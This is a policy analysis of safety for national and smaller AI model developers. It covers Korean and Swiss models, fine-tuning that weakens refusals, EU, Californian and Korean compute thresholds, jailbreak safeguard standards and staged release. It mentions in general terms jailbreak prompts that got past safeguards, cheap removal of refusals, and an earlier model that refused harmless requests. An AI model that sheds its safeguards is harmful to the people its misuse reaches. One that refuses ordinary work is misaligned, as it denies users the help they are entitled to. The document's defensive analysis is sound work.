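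A successful Korean model would also bring new dangers. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest US companies and hopes to come close to the best Chinese open models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The developer of a model that capable could not rely on its limited abilities to prevent serious misuse, as the Swiss team partly could with Apertus. Since anyone can download the Chinese models, Korea would gain little in ability. The main benefits would be knowing what went into the model and having its own if Chinese companies stop publishing their weights.

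### K2 Think changes its base

The university MBZUAI built the first K2 Think by adapting a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights. For K2 Think V2, it switched to its own model, K2-V2, which has 70 billion weights, and kept the later training much the same. MBZUAI credits K2-V2's instruction training for K2 Think V2's high scores on standard safety tests. It also reports that K2 Think V2 no longer tends to refuse harmless requests, as the first version did.

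Because MBZUAI built K2-V2 itself, it knows everything the model was trained on. If the model reveals somebody's personal details, the engineers can look for them in the data and remove them before training the next base model. With Qwen, they could only have tried to train the model not to reveal them.

The comparison does not show that a domestic base is generally safer, because V2 is also more than twice the size of the first version and has new training data. V2 did badly on privacy even though the university controls the data, which makes it possible to fix such a fault with further work.

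### Do refusals survive further training?

Most countries and institutions that adapt a model will use somebody else's base. They usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the work it should do, such as answering questions in Thai. This training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is a request from the new examples, y is the desired answer, π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer, and E is the average over the examples. If the examples contain no refusals, nothing in this formula rewards the model for keeping the refusals it has learned.

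Adapted models often lose some of their original safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on ordinary, harmless examples damaged a model's safeguards. One explanation is that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, so a little further training can undo it.

A model that refuses less often after fine-tuning may still be able to detect harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found this in models that process sound. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for text models, in which fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers it towards a refusal. This would also explain why developers can restore refusals afterwards. That is encouraging for small teams, because repairing this mechanism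 should take much less data than teaching a model from scratch what is dangerous.

Adapting an existing model can weaken its safeguards. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested models made for particular countries or regions, partly with 77 prompts written to get past safeguards. The Thai model Typhoon and a Nordic model were both more vulnerable than Llama 3 8B, the Meta model they were adapted from. These models are small and old, and their developers may not have tried very hard to preserve Llama's refusals.

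The usual precaution is to mix some refusals into the new training examples and test the model before and after training. Suppose the original model answers 5% of harmful requests and the adapted one answers 10%. A team that sends about 430 harmful prompts to each model has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Running the tests takes an afternoon of computer time, plus some time to check the judge that scores the answers.

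The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests did not detect the change. A developer adapting a model should therefore test it with jailbreaks and prompts in the language the developer has added.

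Customers rarely learn whether anyone ran such tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for the document that accompanies a model. Developers would state, among other things, whether they repeated the safety tests after each kind of further training and whether they compared the results with the base model's. The checklist takes almost no effort to fill in, and a ministry choosing between two adapted models could learn a lot from which items each developer left blank.

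### What an adapter cannot see

A country that adapts an existing model can measure how often it refuses requests, but other inherited faults are harder to find. Most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, so the country can't check it for private records or planted documents. The adapted model may also keep the original developer's caution about political topics, or safeguards that barely work in the country's language.

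Further training can change some of this. *Thomson* (2026), a project on national AI models, used written principles for model behaviour from the Public AI project in training, instead of a company's. Anyone can discuss and help write these principles, so the intended values are visible and open to challenge. The principles don't reveal what else the model has learned, though, and values that the new training never touches may stay as they were.

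Countries that adapt a model also depend on its original developer for the next version. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Alibaba already withholds the weights of its flagship model. Copies of older Qwen models will keep working but will fall behind, and nobody outside Alibaba can use the original training data to fix flaws in the base model.

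Even so, adapting is probably the better choice for most countries with little money. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. A government that spends nothing on pretraining can spend more on tests, filters and staff, though the saving helps safety only if part of it is spent that way. Adapting a model that criminals can already download also adds little danger to the world.

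### Pooling with other countries

Much safety work takes about the same effort however many countries use the model. Suppose ten countries each need 20 specialists for tasks that don't depend on language, such as securing the model's weights and testing whether it helps people build weapons, and three more for their own language. They would need 230 people if they worked separately, but could manage with 50 and a few coordinators if they worked together. Pooling probably helps more with safety than with chips, because experienced red-teamers are much harder to hire than chips are to buy.

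Europe has the most developed plans for pooling resources. OpenEuroLLM began in 2025 with about 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a budget of €37.4 million. Its members are building open models that comply with EU law and cover Europe's languages. The whole budget would cover what South Korea pays to rent chips for one team, but not for two. The Centre for Future Generations also lists a newer Frontier AI Initiative, which is meant to produce a leading European model. A joint public laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics centre near Geneva, still seems to be only a proposal.

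None of these projects seems to have published a budget for safety staff. The Centre for Future Generations complains that European money goes mainly to computing and model training, with comparatively little for coping with the risks. It is referring to society's defences in general, including incident monitoring and the protection of infrastructure, so a consortium may well have safety staff who don't appear in public documents. But specialists are scarce enough that a project without money reserved for them will have trouble hiring any. The think tank estimates that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy.

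There is a little evidence that international projects can do this work well. Universities and companies from several European countries jointly built EuroLLM-22B, which did much better than Apertus on HarmBench, though that is only one model and one benchmark.

Shared projects are weak in emergencies, when one person must have the authority to change a filter immediately. The Centre for Future Generations blames Europe's consensus-based decisions for systematic delays, and a consortium would be slow to respond if all its members had to agree on what a model should refuse. A joint laboratory could handle emergencies better than a network of universities because it would employ its own safety team and could let that team stop a release.

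Countries can also share safety work without sharing a model. Ten national developers could jointly pay for one red team, one isolated network for testing agents and one set of refusal examples that each developer translates and adapts. This would bring much of the saving calculated above and leave each government free to choose its own model. It seems a more realistic start than a joint frontier model, and it would still be useful if that model were never built.

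### Buying access

A government that buys access to one of the best-protected closed models gets safeguards it could not build itself, and the company maintains them for all its customers. The government has to choose carefully, since some large labs' models are easy to break, and it still has to test the finished system, as UNICC did.

A country that relies on a foreign AI service does not control whether the service continues. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off foreign users of an American model, and even Britain's testers have lost early access for a time. Some countries may never be able to buy access to the most capable models. *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"* (이, 2026) reports that Bae admitted to parliament on 23 October that South Korea had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bae said that concern about Mythos had prompted work on the 4.7 trillion won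 programme to begin in April.

Korean offices can buy many other models, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Access to Mythos matters for national security, since a country's defenders are at a disadvantage if attackers have a tool that they lack. Bae argues that a domestic frontier model would help with defence. It would help only if it came close to Mythos in ability, and Ryu's more modest target suggests that it may not.

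For everyday public services, the risk of losing access is a weaker argument against buying than it first appears. In the audit of the UN system, GPT-5 got 15.3% of single-fact questions wrong and Apertus 31.0%. If an institution used GPT-5 for nine months of the year and had to fall back on Apertus for three, it would get about

0.75 × 15.3% + 0.25 × 31.0% ≈ 19%

of such questions wrong, still far fewer than if it had used Apertus all year. This assumes that the Apertus system is ready, with its filters installed and tested. The average also hides the timing, because a foreign government is most likely to cut off access during a political crisis, when people may need reliable public information most.

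A service that handles public information is therefore probably safest with a bought model and a tested open-weight substitute. For confidential files, an adapted or domestic model on a ministry's own machines is better, even if it makes more mistakes, provided officials check its answers. Bae made a similar point in September when he defended the contest, arguing that industry often needs models that are cheaper, more specialised or more secure than a frontier model (The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026)).

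## What should laws and standards require of smaller developers?

Governments can make AI safer through the models they build and buy and through the rules they set for developers. The main laws classify developers by how much computing power they use to train a model, and some also by company size. Most smaller developers fall below the thresholds for the strictest duties, so their legal duties involve more documentation than safety testing.

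### The EU's thresholds

The EU's AI Act classifies models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion weights typically takes that many operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced ones and classes it as a systemic risk, meaning that it could seriously affect health, safety or society across the EU.

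Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. A provider that releases a model below the systemic-risk line under a free and open licence, and makes no money from it, needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. None of these basic duties requires a developer to find out whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

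Providers of systemic-risk models must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on. Open-weight models are not exempt. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, but it may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as systemic-risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

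A common rule of thumb shows where a model stands:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. The first version of the larger Apertus model therefore took about

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations. The 2 trillion tokens that the Swiss team added for version 1.5 bring the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴, or 71% of the threshold. Because the total is cumulative, nearly 7 trillion more tokens would put Apertus over the line, even if the extra training made it no more dangerous.

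South Korea's national developers could reach 10²⁵ operations faster. One of Nvidia's B200 chips can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, the 1,000 chips that the state rents for each team would reach the total in a little over four months. If a start-up such as Upstage then offered the model in the EU, it could have the same legal duties there as OpenAI.

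### Exemptions and help for small companies

Developers can easily lose some of the exemptions by making money from a model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines*, this includes charging for commercial use and collecting personal data from people who want access, unless the data is used only for security. The Apertus download page records who has agreed to the model's acceptable-use policy, so the Swiss team may have to show that it keeps these records only for security if it wants the full exemption.

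Organisations that adapt somebody else's model usually have none of these duties. They become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the first Apertus, that would mean training on another 5 trillion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. If the original figure is unknown, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as 10²³ operations for ordinary models. A team adapting a 70-billion-weight model would then reach the limit after about 80 billion tokens, and a national project that teaches a model a new language might well use more.

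Even then, the adapter has to document only its own changes, unless it crosses the limit with a systemic-risk model, in which case it takes on all the duties. This leaves a gap, because a little fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals while using very little of the computing that the law measures.

The EU also publishes a Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission. The transparency chapter includes a ready-made form for documenting a model, which should save a small team some legal fees. Under the safety chapter, small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways, such as through exemptions from some reporting, and can ask the EU's AI Office for help. The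 Act's duties for model providers must also be proportionate, taking into account each provider's size and resources, as Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives a welfare benefit. The delay runs until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the trade association's members had found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. The Omnibus left the computing thresholds and the duties of model providers unchanged.

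The Omnibus also extends some relief to a new class of "small mid-cap" companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies too big to count as small or medium-sized, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They get simpler paperwork for high-risk systems, lower limits on fines, and priority in supervised test programmes known as regulatory sandboxes.

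Universities may benefit less than start-ups because the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise generally excludes organisations in which public bodies control at least a quarter of the capital or votes. A state university with ten people working on a model could therefore miss out on help that a company with 200 engineers receives.

The high-risk rules could also create unexpected work for open developers. The amended Act, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If 50 hospitals and city offices built high-risk systems on Apertus, the Swiss team might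 have to negotiate with each of them. A standard agreement drafted by the AI Office would reduce that work.

### Higher lines elsewhere

California and South Korea set their main thresholds ten times as high as the EU's, at 10²⁶ operations used in training. Training Apertus took about 7% of that amount. The US government's testing framework is voluntary.

| Rules | Who has the main safety duties | What they must do | Who checks |
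|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or named by the Commission | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | AI Office, with power to impose fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish information on each model and report serious incidents; the largest also publish a safety framework | State attorney general |
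| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Take safety measures | Ministry of Science and ICT; no fines until at least January 2027 |
| US federal framework | Leading US developers that volunteer | Give the government access before release | Federal agencies; nobody has to publish the results |

California's law is the only one of the four that uses both computing and revenue to set a developer's duties. A well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has many customers has lighter duties than Google, though its model might be just as dangerous. Considering revenue makes sense if the law is meant to keep paperwork affordable, but less so if it is meant to limit what the model can do.

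South Korea's law, by contrast, applies equally to companies of every size, although small ones lack legal and compliance teams, as Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. In a survey from December 2025, a month before the law took effect, 98% of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Confusion may partly explain this, since the government had still not clearly defined the "high-impact" systems whose operators must publish their plans for reducing risks. Lee gives the law's computing threshold in operations per second, but the number must refer to the total operations used in training, because no computer comes anywhere near that speed.

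The maximum fine for non-compliance is also low, at 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a thousandth of what the state pays to rent chips for one team in its model contest. Lee recommends raising penalties in phases. The government's own frontier programme will probably be the first to reach the law's threshold. Its 10,000 new chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months even if they were no faster than B200s, while a contest team with 1,000 chips would need about three and a half years.

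The US framework follows a June 2026 executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the framework was ready. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said it would not apply to open-weight models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published the framework in September, and neither the government nor the companies have to reveal whether a company took part.

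Leaving out open-weight models spares smaller developers some work, but it also denies them free testing of models that nobody can withdraw after release. A shortage of testers may be one reason for leaving these models out. When Tom's Hardware published *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the US testing centre CAISI had agreements with five large companies and had completed more than 40 assessments, so it may have little time for other developers.

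### The case for lighter duties

One argument for asking less of smaller developers is that weaker models can do less harm. When Swiss specialists tested Apertus 1.5 for help with weapons, they found little that was not already on the web. A long safety investigation of such a model would mostly confirm what a short one had found, and would take scarce experts away from more dangerous models.

The other argument is that some legal duties take the same amount of work however large the developer is. If a law required work that kept two people busy full-time, a company with 2,000 employees would spend 0.1% of its staff on it, and a university team of 20 would spend 10%. The team would probably take those two people from testing or data work, since the people who do that work know the model best, and the law could then leave the model less safe than before. Strict duties might also lead a public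 developer to give up its own model and adapt a foreign one whose training data is not open to inspection.

Both arguments are strong for catastrophic risks such as weapons but weaker for everyday ones. A model does not need much computing power to attribute one country's grant to another, as Apertus did in the UN's document system, or to give a hospital patient bad advice in Serbian. These harms depend more on where people use the model than on how much computing power went into it. The EU's high-risk rules are based on use, so their delay seems a more serious loss for users of small models than the exemptions for open-source developers.

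The EU recently adopted a rule that applies to developers of any size. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Suggested precautions include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. If someone gets around the precautions, what the provider must do depends on how it released the system, including whether the system is open source.

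This seems a reasonable model for other serious harms, since it sets the same goal for everyone but allows for what each provider can control. It is hardest to apply to open-weight models. The ban covers results that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". Removing a model's refusals takes some technical knowledge, but may cost only tens of dollars. If regulators decide that such cheap retraining is not a significant modification, open-weight developers will have to rely mainly on cleaning the training data.

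### What happens when abilities become cheap

The main argument against lighter duties is that a small developer's next model may be able to do what only the best models can do now. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, August 2026) models what this means for governments that try to keep dangerous AI abilities away from people they do not trust.

In the model, everyone who might want an ability compares its value to them with the cost of getting it. Once somebody has demonstrated the ability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because chips improve, training methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More people then find the ability worth the cost. The government will let only a certain number have it and must stop the rest from getting it, so its task grows every year even if its policy stays the same, and may eventually exceed what it can sustain.

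To illustrate with invented numbers how quickly this could happen, suppose the cost starts at $100 million and halves every year, the government tolerates 50 organisations having the ability, and watching each of the others costs $100,000 a year.

| Years since the first demonstration | Cost of reproducing the ability | Organisations that want it at that price | Organisations to hold back | Yearly cost of watching them |
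|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 5 | $3.1 million | 300 | 250 | $25 million |
| 10 | $98,000 | 10,000 | 9,950 | $995 million |

The last figure is about 12 times what Britain appears to spend each year on its AI Security Institute. Export controls on chips would raise the cost of the ability and so delay the growth. If a control multiplies the cost by m, and the cost halves every h years, the control buys

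h × log₂(m)

years. In the illustration, doubling the cost buys one year, and multiplying it by eight buys three. Sytsma's conclusion is similar: such controls buy time but may not contain an ability permanently. Governments can extend that time with methods of enforcement that don't become much more expensive as the number of people to watch grows. They should use it to build defences, and to control the other things an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the AI model is everywhere.

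Sytsma's framework is deliberately simple and does not show how fast costs will fall for any particular ability, but recent experience fits its general direction. The UK institute found that two open-weight models caught up with closed models on hacking tasks within four to seven months.

The argument counts against a fixed computing threshold, since better training methods will let developers reach today's most dangerous abilities with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes, but the Act's goals conflict. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering the same dangerous abilities.

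The legal definition supports raising it, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones available. A model released in 2028 could be as good at hacking as the best models of 2026 and still be so far behind the leaders that its developer could argue the strict duties don't apply. Exempting the developer would sometimes be reasonable, because defenders will by then have used better models to find and fix many flaws in their software. It would be much less safe in biology, where a vaccine or a new safety rule can take years.

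Falling costs don't justify imposing a large lab's full duties on every university, though. Law-abiding developers would comply, but the people Sytsma's model is about would not, and each new developer would add to the cost of checking. It would make more sense to base the strict duties on what a model can do. Before publishing any general-purpose weights, a developer could run a short set of tests on hacking and biology, including on a copy with its refusals removed. If the model scored clearly below open-weight models that anyone can already download, no further steps would follow. If it came close to them, a safety institute would examine it more closely.

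Most smaller developers could afford the short tests, particularly if an institute supplied them. However, comparing new models with existing ones could let the danger grow gradually, because a series of models that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last can add up to a large increase. At least some of the limits should therefore be absolute, such as a level of help with biological weapons that no published model may exceed.

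### A minimum standard for safeguards

Laws usually require safeguards to be adequate but leave others to define "adequate". FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards offers one definition. Its first version lists popular jailbreak techniques that a model should withstand, and methods for systematically combining them. The techniques are not secret; *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the building blocks of some successful attacks came from public forums, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

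Almost anyone could afford to run the attacks. If a test used 100,000 prompts, with 3,000 tokens for each prompt and answer combined, and computing cost $1 per million tokens, it would cost about $300, plus a similar amount for an AI judge. Building safeguards that pass would cost much more, since the strongest ones took more than a year to build.

The standard also fits open-weight models badly, since the layers outside the model are not part of the download. Applying it to the finished service would be fairer. The developer of Apertus could then state that the model does not meet the standard alone, and a city office using the model would have to meet it by adding a filter. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that companies report on each major form in which they offer a model. It also recommends that they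 publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests, which would stop a developer from passing by refusing everything.

FAR.AI could not check thousands of services itself, and had tested only four models when it launched its leaderboard. A national institute could run the attacks for public bodies, and private testing firms could run them for other developers. Testers will need to repeat the attacks regularly, because FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks improve. A small developer should have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to meet each new version of the standard.

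Free templates can reduce the cost of the paperwork. UK AISI has published a five-step process for evaluating safeguards, which begins with the developer stating clearly what its safeguards are supposed to achieve. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft policy that anyone may copy, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on California's law. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either, and does not claim that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

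Companies much smaller than OpenAI have written frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the start-ups Magic and Cohere among the companies that have published one. But a small team can adapt a template in a few days without getting any better at testing, so regulators should also ask for test results.

### An international standard for red-teaming

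Two teams can both report that they red-teamed a model and mean very different things. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are trying to standardize this kind of testing. In November 2025 they issued a general specification for testing AI systems, which covers training data quality, bias, deliberate attacks and whether a system gets worse over time. ETRI, the South Korean research institute that first proposed the specification, is now leading work on a separate standard for red-teaming, which will define common terms, procedures and methods. ETRI aims to finish it in December 2027.

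Most of the EU's high-risk rules take effect that month, so developers will have little time to use the standard to prepare. The EU delayed those rules partly because other technical standards were late, and it could delay them again. ETRI presents the general specification as a basis for the tests that Korean and EU law require. But under the EU's law, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows European standards that the EU has formally recognised. An ISO document may influence those standards but would not replace them.

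Such standards mostly describe how to test, so a developer can follow them correctly even if its model fails many of the tests. They still help customers, who can at least tell what a developer did. The general specification also lets testers concentrate on the greatest risks, which suits a team that can't test everything. A small developer could probably follow the procedures with its existing staff, but paying an outside body to certify this every year would be harder. Certification should therefore be optional for research models and required only for models that a public service or high-risk system depends on.

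Certifiers will need staff who can tell good red-teaming from bad. Otherwise, they will end up checking only that the documents are complete. Regulators have the same problem. The EU's July law urges the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the Office will be trying to hire much the same people as the developers it supervises.

### Releasing weights in stages

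A developer can widen access to a model step by step rather than making it either open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes basing the degree of openness on a risk assessment and on evidence that the model is safe. It notes that this decision has no common standard, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

A developer might first give the model to outside testers, then offer it through a website where filters still work, and publish the weights only after several months without a serious problem. The website stage would give smaller developers records of real attacks, which they badly lack, but it costs money. A company such as LG already runs a service, while a university would need a partner like Public AI to run one and an agreement to receive the records. For a small model clearly weaker than ones already available,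 the delay would bring little benefit, and a good set of tests before release should be enough.

Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes and outside experts to assess the models. South Korea would first need to create a way for companies to submit unreleased models to its institute. Countries without an institute could rely on another country's assessment if the testers publish enough for others to judge it. The proposal works only if developers of stronger models also take part, because otherwise the careful developers would lose users without making anyone safer.

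Licences are a poor substitute for a careful release decision. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. An acceptable-use policy can still guide a newsroom or ministry that wants to follow the rules, but it will not stop someone who wants to cause harm.

### Rules for public buyers

A government can set conditions for what it buys without passing a new law. It could require the developer or operator of a chatbot to provide test results for every language the service offers, name a person who deals with faults, and promise to repeat the tests after each update. Because the buyer would test the finished service, it would catch faults like those in the UN's system.

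The cost of testing could still exclude small suppliers. If an independent test costs $50,000, it adds 50% to a $100,000 contract but only 0.5% to a $10 million one. The buyer could pay for the test, or several buyers could accept the same result and split the cost. Ten cities using the same Apertus chatbot would then pay $5,000 each, plus the cost of checking their own documents and settings.

Most city offices would not know how to judge the results, so they would need a central team that reads test reports for all public buyers. That team should also repeat a sample of the tests, since suppliers have a reason to report only their best results. South Korea could easily add a minimum safety score to its contest for national models. The ministry already evaluates every competing model, and could refuse to fund the next stage for a team whose model scores below it.
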